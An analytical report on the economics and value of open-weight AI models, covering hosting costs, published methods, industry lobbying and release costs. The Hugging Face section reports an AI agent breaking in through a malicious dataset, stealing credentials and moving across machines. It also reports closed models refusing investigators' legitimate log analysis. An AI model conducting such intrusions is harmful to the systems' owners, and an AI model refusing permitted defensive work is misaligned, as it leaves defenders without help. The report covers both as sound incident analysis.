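- The rivals in the "three to four times" comparison were Western open models. Reflection's chart of tokens used did include the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8, but not DeepSeek, whose models are known for low costs. Antonoglou said that Beam compared well with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis said early signs pointed to Beam being among the most token-efficient open models for its level of ability.
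- Reflection estimated the computation per token from the number of active weights. That is not a price. Reflection had not set one for its own service when it released the weights, so nobody could calculate what a task would cost there.
- Tokens per task do not show how many tasks the model solves.

The last omission can reverse the result. Suppose Beam costs a third as much per attempt as GLM 5.3, which is more than Reflection claimed, and checking is free. Beam would cost about 45% less per solved task at the DeepSWE success rates in the table. It would cost 2.7 times as much at the Terminal-Bench 4.0 rates, because it fails more than 95% of the time on that benchmark. Beam could therefore save money for a buyer with many fairly easy tasks, but a buyer with hard tasks would lose money and time.

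Beam's best-documented customers are in government. In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Energy and the US Department of War. Both agreements came about five months before Reflection announced Beam, so they are better evidence of demand for an American supplier than of Beam's quality. Corporate partners such as Baseten, an inference provider, host Beam and set their own prices. They are resellers, so their support does not show how many companies use Beam for their own work.

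Beam's position among American models weakened within weeks, when Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small. Inkling beats Beam on eleven of the twelve tests in Amazon's full table and has only 17 billion active weights. Beam is somewhat smaller overall and may still use fewer tokens per task. A buyer who values neither advantage and can accept Inkling's licence has little reason to choose Beam.

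### Mistral Large 4

Mistral AI argued in August 2026 that Europe needs open models and data centres in its own region to control its AI future. That autumn, the company released Large 4, which has a trillion weights. Large 4 is ahead of Beam on all four tests in the table above and behind GLM 5.3 on three of them.

Large 4 is the natural choice for a European ministry or bank that wants a European company to take responsibility for the model, support it and supply the next version. A buyer that only needs its data to stay in Europe could run GLM 5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo on European machines and get better results on most of these tests.

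Running Mistral Large 4 privately takes a server with eight GPUs and over a terabyte of GPU memory, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026). A smaller organisation might prefer to rent from a provider in Europe, but would have to trust the provider with its data. Gupta points out in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that the most cautious European buyers face the highest costs.

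### When self-hosting pays

A buyer can rent Ergo by the token or run it privately. On Bedrock, Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, which takes its figures from Amazon's announcement and model card. Input that repeats part of an earlier request costs $0.03 per million tokens because Amazon has stored the earlier calculations. For private use, the smallest official version of the weights is 626 GB.

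Guides to running Ergo start with a server that has eight Nvidia B200 or H200 chips, which costs $400,000 to $500,000, according to Gupta. Eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory, which leaves some 500 GB for requests in progress once Ergo is loaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 1.4 terabytes, would not fit on that server, so Ergo has an advantage here despite being the weaker model.

The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

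1. The server costs $480,000, lasts four years and then has no value, which comes to $10,000 a month.
2. Power, cooling and space cost $3,000 a month.
3. Part of an engineer's time costs $7,000 a month.
4. The model reads three input tokens for every output token it writes.
5. Each chip produces 342 output tokens per second when fully busy.

The speed is the least certain figure. It comes from vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), which reports it for a different model, MiniMax M3, on AMD chips handling 32 requests at once. More simultaneous requests might raise the total speed, but Ergo could also be considerably slower. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as writing that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first.

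The private server costs $20,000 a month whether or not anyone uses it. On Bedrock, each million output tokens costs $3, plus $3 for the three million input tokens that go with them. The two options therefore cost the same at

$20,000 ÷ $6 = 3,333 million output tokens a month,

or about 13.3 billion tokens including the input. In output alone, that is about 118,000 jobs like Bien's every month.

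Agents resend much of the same text at every step, so caching can make the hosted service much cheaper. If 80% of the input is cached, three million input tokens cost about $0.67 instead of $3, and the break-even point rises to 5.4 billion output tokens. At the assumed speed, the server could produce at most 7.2 billion a month.

| How much of its capacity the server uses | Output tokens per month | Private server | Bedrock, no caching | Bedrock, 80% of input cached |
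|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 billion | $20,000 | $43,200 | $26,400 |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | $20,000 | $21,600 | $13,200 |
| 25% | 1.8 billion | $20,000 | $10,800 | $6,600 |
| 10% | 0.7 billion | $20,000 | $4,300 | $2,600 |

The server has to run at 46% of its capacity to break even without caching, and at 76% with it. If employees use it only during a 40-hour week, it cannot get above 24%. To break even, it would also need work to do at night, such as testing code or sorting documents. If Ergo ran at half the assumed speed, the server would have to run at 93% of its capacity to break even without caching, and it would never break even with caching.

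Renting the eight-chip server instead of buying it costs $23,360 for a full month, at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. The engineer's time brings the total to $30,360, which puts the break-even point at 5.1 billion output tokens, or 70% of capacity. With caching, the break-even point is 8.3 billion, more than the server could produce. However, a renter can save money by shutting the server down when nobody needs it, while an owner can't recover the purchase price that way.

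The hosted service was also cheaper in a practical test. Gupta reports that the technical site ComputingForGeeks rented a server with eight H200s to run Ergo and paid about twice Bedrock's price. Competition may widen the difference. Two days after the launch, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, the cheapest of which charged 10% less than Amazon. A company that needs a backup server would pay twice as much for hardware.

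Few companies, then, will save money by running Ergo themselves. Those that do it anyway are paying for privacy and control. In the table, keeping everything in house at 25% use with caching costs roughly $13,400 a month more than renting. The server can also run a better model of similar size when one comes out.

### How Hugging Face used an open model after a break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. When the company published its account, it did not yet know that the agent was running on OpenAI's models.

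The investigators wanted AI to help them analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in house.

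This is a strong example of a benefit from open weights, because the better closed models were available but did not do the work. It is a weaker argument for publishing a less capable open model, because Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 despite its Chinese origin and does not report trying anything less capable.

A weaker model would probably have managed part of the job. Picking out internet addresses, file names and credentials from log entries is fairly simple, and the team could have split the log into small pieces. Telling decoys from real damage is harder, because the model has to connect events that may be far apart. A mistake there could do serious harm if it left a stolen password in use. One reader commented on Hugging Face's post to ask whether Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion weights, would have been good enough. Another replied only that GLM-5.2 itself could run on four small machines.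 A company could find out in advance which models are good enough by giving several of them the log of a past incident and counting what each one misses.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before an attack. For an organisation that may not use Chinese models, a somewhat weaker American or European one would be far more useful than a closed model that refuses. Closed developers can reduce this advantage by removing the cause of refusals for approved customers. After the incident, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive safety filters, according to the security news site The Record. Customers with such access still have to send their data to OpenAI.

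## Judging whether another developer helps the rest of the field

Supporters of open models often argue that every new developer helps the others, even one whose models lag behind. This claim combines several benefits, each of which depends on a different condition.

| Claimed benefit | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Published methods save other developers experiments | The developer reports something new that others can reuse |
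| Competition lowers prices | Some buyers would switch to the new model |
| Users depend less on any one supplier | The new developer could replace a supplier that stopped publishing |
| Shared tools improve | The developer publishes its improvements |
| Engineers gain experience | The developer, or someone who hires its staff, builds a better model later |

### What a published method can save

In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) bases his case on China, where the leading developers publish their models. He argues that their thorough technical reports show rivals which ideas work, so rivals can skip some experiments. He thinks this could let Chinese companies keep building for longer than outsiders expect.

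How much they save depends on how much computing goes into experiments. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the GPU hours that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to develop Olmo 3. The final training runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million hours, and the other 82% went on work such as searching for good settings, comparing data mixtures, and runs that failed. Experiments took 68.5% of the computing for pre-training and over 91% for each stage of post-training. The share was about 50% for the institute's earlier models, and rose because each new stage of training needs its own experiments.

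Denain and Wu (2026) reached a similar result from company accounts in their work for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of calculations, the speed chips reach in practice, and the hourly price of a chip. They compared the results with their earlier estimate for OpenAI.

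The table adds a simple calculation. If published reports make some share of a developer's other research computing unnecessary, then

saving = total research computing × share not spent on final runs × share made unnecessary.

| Developer | Research computing | Final runs | Everything else | Saving if a tenth is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, for Olmo 3 | $16.7 million | 18% | $13.7 million | $1.4 million |
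| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 23% | $109 million | $11 million |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12% | $189 million | $19 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% | $4.5 billion | $450 million |

The Ai2 figure uses Ettinger and colleagues' assumed price of $2 per GPU hour and leaves out the computing used to generate training data. The company figures are less certain. Excluding MiniMax's video models, for example, would lower its final runs' share of the total from 23% to about 12%.

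A saving of $1.4 million would pay for nearly half of Olmo 3's final runs, but a tenth may be too much to expect from one report. "Everything else" includes generating training data, basic research and models that the company never released, and a developer has to repeat some experiments because its data and hardware differ from everyone else's. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that failed experiments made up 10% of the computing for Moshi, a speech model, and the final training less than 4%. A report that warned of every failure would therefore have saved at most a tenth. To save more, a report has to give settings that work, so that others can skip the search for them.

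Reports also overlap, so each new one saves other developers less. Suppose each report makes a tenth of the remaining experiments unnecessary. For a developer with Ai2's budget, the first report saves $1.4 million, but the twentieth saves only about $185,000. If ten developers use the twentieth report, they save $1.85 million between them, which is still far more than it costs to write. A report whose developer only followed a known recipe would save them nothing.

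Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings. A developer that copies what works should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. The test may also miss real savings, because a developer with a fixed number of chips would probably use the time saved to run other experiments.

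### Two designs that other developers reused

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is a good example of a model that trails its competitors but has a useful design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) lists its Intelligence Index score as 47.7, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Nemotron also came last on both of the independent tests of office and professional work that Amazon later reported.

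Nemotron's design, LatentMoE, changes how a model uses its experts, blocks of the network that each process only some of the tokens. Normally the model sends each expert the full list of numbers that represents a token. LatentMoE compresses the list first, which reduces the memory and communication each expert needs and lets the model use more experts. In the comparison in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the standard model used lists of 4,096 numbers and 6 of its 128 experts at a time. The LatentMoE version compressed the lists to 1,024 numbers and used 22 of 512 experts, while needing about the same resources to run. In *LatentMoE* (2026), Elango, Bhatia and colleagues tested the design on models of up to 95 billion weights and found it consistently more accurate for the same amount of computing.

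Kimi K3 has nearly thirty times as many weights as the largest of those test models. NVIDIA (2026) lists "Stable LatentMoE" as part of K3's architecture, and the name makes it very likely that Moonshot adapted Nvidia's design. K3 came out only about a month after Nemotron 3 Ultra, too soon for Moonshot to have learned from Ultra's weights, so it probably used the papers, which Nvidia had published about half a year earlier. Moonshot says that K3's design and training changes together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that came from LatentMoE.

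The other example starts with Kimi Linear, a smaller model in which Moonshot introduced a method called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). In ordinary attention, a model stores information about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. KDA instead keeps a fixed-size table. For each new token, it looks up what the table already holds under that token's key, compares this with the new information, and writes only the difference. Older information fades at a rate the model sets separately for each row of the table.

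KDA refines Gated DeltaNet, a method from late 2024 that owed much to university researchers. Moonshot then used KDA in Kimi K3. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 also follows Kimi Linear in leaving out the usual markers of each token's position.

Another developer later adopted KDA. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion weights that uses KDA in three of every four attention layers. Its developers first compared KDA with Gated DeltaNet on models of 5 to 15 billion weights. The models with KDA scored about two to six percentage points higher in mathematics and five points higher on a measure of broad knowledge. The developers did not have to invent either method, but they still paid to run their own tests before trusting Moonshot's results.

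### Whether the benefit comes from the weights or the report

For a developer that trains its own models, most of the benefit of a release comes from its report. Such a developer can build a model with LatentMoE without Nemotron's weights. Lambert's argument therefore supports publishing detailed reports more than publishing weights.

Published weights let outsiders check a developer's report and add to it. Kimi K3, for example, has a feature called Attention Residuals, which lets each layer choose how much to draw on the results of earlier layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examined K3's published weights and code and found a detail that a report would be unlikely to mention: K3 stores 187 sets of numbers for making these choices, one of which it never uses.

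A good model's weights can also save another developer work directly. A company that starts from Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight base model avoids about 1.1 million GPU hours of training, worth $2.2 million at Ai2's assumed price. Other developers train their own models on an open model's answers, which is called distillation. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* reports that Thinking Machines relied on Chinese open models to get its reinforcement learning started, since the leading closed developers' terms forbid using their models this way. For either purpose, though, a developer would normally choose a stronger model over a trailing one.

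Closed developers read the reports too, and publish much less. Lambert expects them to gain less because they are some months ahead. That is plausible when a report describes a method they already know, but a new design like LatentMoE could help them as much as anyone, and they have more chips to use it with. A report may therefore speed up the whole field without helping open developers catch up.

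### Whether the twentieth-best model adds competition

A new model lowers prices only if it gives buyers a better deal on some task. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, illustrates this with three suppliers of an identical product. Each can make ten units, and their costs per unit are $10, $15 and $20. Buyers want 25 units at $20. The price settles at about $20, because buyers need the third supplier for the last five units.

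If a fourth supplier joins them with a cost of $25, it sells nothing and the price stays the same. If it can make ten units at $12 each, the most expensive supplier loses most or all of its sales and the price falls to somewhere between $15 and $20. The effect depends on the newcomer's cost, and the same is true of AI models on tasks that many of them can do equally well. The twentieth-best model on a general index could be the cheapest way to sort customer emails, and it would then put pressure on every other supplier of that service, which it would not do if its cost were only average.

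A single open model can create competition, because many inference providers can offer it and undercut each other. A second model of the same quality and running cost can then do little to lower the price further. A second model helps more when some buyers can use only one supplier. For example, an agency that must buy American may benefit more from a second good American model than from a tenth good Chinese one.

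A low price per token does not always save buyers money. In July 2026, Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 cost about as much per task. Thompson thought prices were high mainly because there were too few chips to meet demand. Another model adds no chips, so it can ease the shortage only by doing the same work with less computing.

### Whether it makes users less dependent

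Companies sometimes stop publishing their models' weights. Thompson notes that Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026 and then promised to release Qwen 3.8. In the meantime, anyone who had planned to use the next Qwen model needed an alternative.

The first few alternative suppliers give most of the protection. If each supplier has a 20% chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 20% with one supplier, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. A twentieth supplier makes almost no difference. But suppliers are not independent, since a single law could cut a company off from every Chinese developer. One capable developer elsewhere would therefore help more than several more in China, though it would help less if it still needed Chinese models to train its own, as Thinking Machines did.

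A supplier is useful as a backup only if it keeps publishing, which depends on why it publishes. Brand and Lambert (2026) divide developers into three groups in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*.

- Companies such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Poolside exist mainly to build models near the frontier. Poolside has promised to publish its weights by default.
- Large technology companies publish models to sell something else. Nvidia wants people to run models on its chips, and Alibaba uses open models to attract customers for its closed ones.
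- Product companies such as JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, train small models for their own products. They lose little by publishing these, because customers pay for the product.

According to Lambert's *Kimi K3*, many Chinese developers began publishing because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from users around San Francisco. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks they publish partly out of conviction and partly because they are behind and few people would pay for a Chinese model that is not among the best. Publishing can also make up for a shortage of chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve those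 customers.

Nvidia's motive for publishing should last as long as it sells chips, and it also gives Nvidia a reason to want others to copy its methods. A startup that publishes for attention may stop once it has enough paying customers. Before counting a new developer as a long-term alternative, buyers should ask whether its reason for publishing will last.

### Shared tools and divided effort

Developers sometimes publish software along with a model, and it can be useful to others whatever the model's quality. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes three tools that Moonshot released with K3. FlashKDA runs the new attention method quickly, MoonEP spreads the experts' work evenly over many chips, and AgentENV creates isolated virtual computers in which a model can practise tasks. K3's training used 51 million of these virtual computers.

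Lambert observes that companies often take an open tool, improve it privately and sell the better version, while the public version falls behind. In May 2026 he knew of no fully open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. A newcomer that published one would help other developers a great deal, even if its own model were mediocre.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that people in the debate focus too much on weights. In his view, a market stays open when people can easily replace one part with another, as they could with the Apache web server and the software around it in the 1990s. His colleague Addy Osmani told him that almost nobody Osmani works with alters weights, but that they constantly rewrite the software around the model. Such users can try a new model more easily if it works with their existing tools.

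This also leads to the objection that near-identical models divide users and the people who maintain tools. Ten different architectures and five popular programs for running them could require fifty adaptations. Users spread over ten models also write fewer guides and report fewer faults for each. These problems are plausible, but their size is mostly guesswork. A model adds very little to them if it uses an existing architecture or if nobody adopts it. It adds the most if it has an unusual design and just enough users to need support.

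One shared base model would avoid much of this duplication. Lambert explains that developers rarely build on one because a good model has to fit its maker's data, hardware and software, which all keep changing. He still thinks a consortium would be far more efficient and may eventually be the only affordable way to build frontier open models.

### Whether a weak first model leads to a strong one

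Thinking Machines is probably the closest recent example. It released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Lambert considered Inkling strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3. Within a few months the company released Inkling 2 Small, which was the leading American open model until Amazon published Ergo.

Ai2 also made rapid progress in competition mathematics between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. But Ai2 had built models before OLMo 2, and much of the improvement came from training Olmo 3 to reason at length, a method other open developers had already used. Kimi Linear has the clearest technical link to a stronger successor, since K3 uses parts of its design, but Moonshot was already a leading developer when it built K3.

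None of this shows that publishing the earlier model caused the later one to improve. Engineers learn from training a model whether or not anyone outside the company can download it. Publishing adds outside criticism and perhaps makes recruiting easier. It also lets other developers learn from the same work, though they learn mostly from the report on the model. The examples are also biased, because people remember the developers that improved and forget those that published one poor model and gave up. A developer that defends a weak release by pointing to the experience it gained should therefore be able to say what it learned and have the money for another attempt.

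### Dean Ball's argument that open models slow progress

The day after Moonshot launched K3, Ball argued in four steps that strong open models hold the field back. He called them "inherently decelerationist" in a post that onusoz (2026) copied in full.

1. The developer of a leading model can charge high prices only for a few months, until rivals catch up. Ball had made this point in a June essay that Willison (2026) quoted.
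2. A strong open model lets buyers switch sooner, which shortens that period and pushes prices down.
3. The leading developer then has less profit to reinvest, and investors have less reason to pay for its next, more expensive model.
4. In the end, perhaps only governments will pay for frontier models. Ball called this outcome "full AI communism".

A few months could determine whether a developer makes a profit on a model. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, while it leads. The developer makes $1 billion overall if the lead lasts six months, but loses $1 billion if it lasts four.

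Ball works for OpenAI, which sells closed models, as critics quickly pointed out. But Lambert, one of the best-known supporters of open models, agrees with him about the economics. He expects strong open models to reduce closed developers' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, though he doubts this will be enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies. He also thinks slower progress at the frontier would be good for society, since it would give people more time to solve the problems that new abilities bring and would concentrate less power in a few companies.

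Others object to measuring progress only at the frontier. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) describes an exchange in which Neil Chilson argued to Ball that using AI on real problems also counts as acceleration. Ball accepted this for the short term but still thought investment would suffer in the long term.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that cheap substitutes do not necessarily discourage investment. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of cloud computing on it and made their money from other products. Stout also thinks Ball's argument contradicts itself, because if customers still pay for the best models, free ones are little threat, and if they stop paying, the best models were not worth the price. This does not follow, because customers may value a new ability highly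 and still refuse to pay much for it once they can download a good copy. Its developer may then never recover the cost of inventing it, which is the problem patents exist to address.

Thompson gives a stronger reply, which is that he expects the leading developers to keep earning money after others catch up, because they have had months to make their models cheaper to run and serve far more customers. In the example above, a developer with a four-month lead would make a profit after all if it earned another $150 million a month for the following year. He also expects sales to grow much faster than training costs. Both are forecasts, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3.

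Whoever is right, the argument is about strong open models. A trailing model that few people would choose over existing ones takes little income from frontier developers. It also does little to lower prices, because much of what buyers save is income that some developer loses. A middling release may take most of its customers from other open developers, such as those that fund research by hosting their own models.

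### The industry letter of July 2026

A week after Ball's post, 25 companies and organisations published a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models at the time. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by August 2.

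The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower costs, and customers to gain control over their data and models. They accept that published weights can't be recalled, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to fund shared datasets and tests, and to avoid premature restrictions. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept action against unlawful copying of closed models.

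Most of the signatories have something to gain.

| Signatories | Examples | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | More organisations buy hardware to run models |
| Cloud companies and inference providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Baseten | More models to host and charge for |
| Software companies | Box, ServiceNow, Replit | Cheaper models and less dependence on suppliers that may become rivals |
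| Developers of open models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the startups they fund |
| Developers of mostly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Less obvious, though both also publish some open models |

OpenAI and Google were not original signatories but joined over the following days. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position, and the table mostly supports this. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it signed even though strong open models threaten its income and its head of strategic futures had just criticised them.

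Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a response published by Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disputed their claims about safety because he thinks attackers may benefit more than defenders, especially in biology, where an attacker might create a dangerous virus quickly but a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position would leave most trailing models unrestricted, and it also suits Anthropic, which competes with the strongest open models.

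Artzi called the whole debate opportunistic and thought everyone involved seemed to keep it shallow. The signatories' interests do not make their claims false, but they offered no figures on prices or on savings for other developers. They also defended open weights in general, without addressing whether one more model adds anything to the many that people can already download. Amodei did not address this either, but he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and wrote that "they don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". This is true for someone who downloads a finished model, but not for the developer that paid to train it.

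## Counting what a poor release costs

A developer first decides to train a model and later decides whether to publish it, but people who call a weak open model a waste of money often treat these as one decision. By the second decision, the training money is a sunk cost, because keeping the weights private will not recover it. Only spending and effort that someone can still avoid count against publishing, such as safety tests, documentation and the time other people will spend on the model.

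Suppose a developer has spent $80 million on a model that turns out mediocre. Publishing it properly would cost another $3 million and would be worth $5 million to the people who use it. Counting that benefit, publishing would cut the project's loss from $80 million to $78 million, so the developer should publish, even though critics would be right that training the model was a mistake. If the model were worth only $1 million to its users, publishing would add $2 million to the loss. A developer that could keep the model private and sell access to it should also count the income it gives up by publishing, though a weak model rarely earns much.

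### When the hope of publishing keeps a bad run going

A developer thinks about the release while it is still training the model, so the decisions to finish training and to release are not fully separate. If it expects a release to bring praise, investors and job applicants, it may finish a run that it should have cancelled.

Suppose tests halfway through the $80 million run show that the model will trail its rivals. The developer should stop if finishing costs another $40 million and would give users and researchers $15 million in benefits. But if it also expects $30 million worth of publicity, finishing looks worthwhile, because the total benefit of $45 million exceeds the cost. Much of that publicity would be attention and investment taken from other developers, so society would spend $40 million to gain little more than $15 million.

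It is hard to say how often this happens, since companies seldom announce the runs they cancel. But the incentive is easy to see at Reflection AI, which publicly committed to open models before it had released one. According to Huxiu's *美国版 DeepSeek 交卷了* (2026), the company has raised over $4 billion and is valued at about $25 billion, and its investors are betting on more than Beam. A company in that position would find it very awkward to say it had nothing to publish.

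Reflection also had a better reason to train a model. Huxiu reports that Reflection's founders had not planned to train one from scratch, because they expected to build on strong Western open models. After DeepSeek V3 came out, they waited several months for an American equivalent, then started their own when none appeared. By the time Beam was ready, other American developers were filling that gap.

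A developer can guard against this by setting dates and minimum scores before a run starts, and stopping the run if the model misses them. It can also promise to publish the training logbook of a cancelled run, so that other teams could still learn from the failure and the staff would get some credit for stopping.

### What Beam's training cost

Reflection reported that it used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for four weeks in Beam's reinforcement-learning stage, and both Marshall and Huxiu repeat those figures. If every chip ran the whole time, the total is

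10,500 × 28 days × 24 hours = 7.056 million GPU-hours.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of a B300, a close relative of the GB300, at $10.85 an hour on November 28. At that rate, the run cost about $77 million, or 77 cents for each of the model's 100 million attempts at a task.

Estimating the other parts of the training requires more assumptions. Some of it took place in isolated computing environments, for which Reflection rented up to 883,006 virtual processors. For pre-training, a common rule of thumb is six calculations per active weight per token. Beam has 23 billion active weights and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so by that rule its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

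| Part of the training | Assumptions | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, GPUs | $10.85 per GPU-hour | $77 million |
| Reinforcement learning, practice environments | Peak use for all four weeks, at 3 cents per processor-hour | $18 million at most |
| Pre-training | 1,000 trillion calculations per second per GPU, at the same hourly price | $10 million |

The GPU-hours in the table add up to about 8 million. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that training Beam took two months and "several thousand" graphics cards. Eight million GPU-hours over two months is an average of about 5,400 cards, which is consistent with that report.

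The price is less certain than the hours. The B300's rental price fell 5.7% in the week before that reading, and large customers with long contracts usually pay less. At $5 an hour, the reinforcement learning would have cost $35 million. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) allows a rough check, since it reports that Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month from July 2026 for GB300s and other hardware, or about $138 million for four weeks. If Reflection ran the reinforcement learning on just over half of that hardware, it paid close to the market price.

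None of this includes the cost of experiments. The developers that Denain and Wu studied spent 10% to 23% of their research computing on final runs. If Reflection did the same, Beam's computing cost between $400 million and $1 billion. That is plausible, since Reflection owed SpaceX over $500 million in rent between July and mid-October.

The cost to society also depends on what else the chips could have been used for. In September 2026, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero", so a poor run at that time probably kept chips from somebody with a better use for them. By early December there were signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI startups that may have rented too much. Such a developer can cancel a poor run and recover part of the rent by subletting the machines. Even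 a long lease may be less binding than it looks. According to FutureSearch, Reflection's deal with SpaceX runs through 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so Reflection is committed to only about $450 million at any time.

A developer's income may also not keep pace with these costs. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

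### What publishing adds to the developer's bill

Developers rarely say what a release costs. The budget below is an estimate for a careful release of a model like Beam, assuming each staff member costs $400,000 a year.

| Work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training study, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss | 100,000 GPU-hours at $10.85 | $1.1 million |
| The developer's own safety tests | 10 people for three months | $1.0 million |
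| Outside testers | Four organisations at $250,000 | $1.0 million |
| Documentation, compressed versions and code to run the model | 10 people for two months | $0.7 million |
| Answering questions and fixing faults | Five people for a year | $2.0 million |
| Total | | $5.8 million |

That is less than 8% of the $77 million for reinforcement learning. A developer whose model is clearly weaker than existing ones in every dangerous field could skip most of the testing and spend perhaps half as much.

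However, the $77 million already spent is no reason to spend another $5.8 million. The developer should compare the $5.8 million with the benefits of the release to itself and others. A model that nobody needs is not worth releasing, even at low cost. The developer may also be tempted to save money by leaving out the documentation and working code, but this is a mistake because each user then has to do that work separately.

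Reflection did much of this work itself. Deutscher lists compressed versions of Beam, settings for several popular inference programs, and templates for fine-tuning. Reflection also supplied tools for checking how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards, and a small helper model that makes Beam cheaper to run by drafting answers for it to correct.

### What it costs everyone else

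Other people pay for a release in at least four ways, and a developer has little reason to count them.

Deutscher notes that adapting a model to one of the programs people use to run models can take a significant amount of work. If two engineers need three weeks for each of five programs, the cost is about $230,000 before maintenance. Well-known developers get help with this quickly. When Meta released its small Muse Glimmer model in August 2026, Hugging Face (2026) worked with Meta so that several programs could run it on the first day. Engineers who adapt a poor model have less time to adapt a good one.

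Independent evaluators also spend time on a poor release. Automated tests are fairly cheap to run, but few specialists can examine a model for dangerous skills, and examining a harmless model leaves them less time for risky ones. A developer can save them time by publishing its own results in enough detail for them to decide whether the model needs their attention.

If the developer abandons the model, companies that fine-tuned it lose some of their work. They can usually keep their training examples, but they have to train and test the replacement. If 100 companies have each spent $50,000 and must repeat half the work, they lose $2.5 million in total.

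Finally, inflated claims lead people to choose the wrong model. If 500 companies each waste $10,000 of staff time on a model because of a misleading score, the total is $5 million, nearly as much as the developer's release budget. Companies that then build a product with it lose far more.

All of these harms depend on how much attention a model gets. A model that hardly anyone downloads does almost no harm to other people, however poorly it performs. A disappointing model harms others most when it comes from a famous developer that has oversold it.

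### Llama 4

Meta was the leading Western publisher of open-weight models when it began promoting Llama 4. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive and that the goal for Llama 4 was to lead. The company released two models on Saturday, April 5, and announced a third that was still in training.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | What Meta said |
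|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Could take in 10 million tokens at once |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Comparable to DeepSeek V3 in reasoning and coding |
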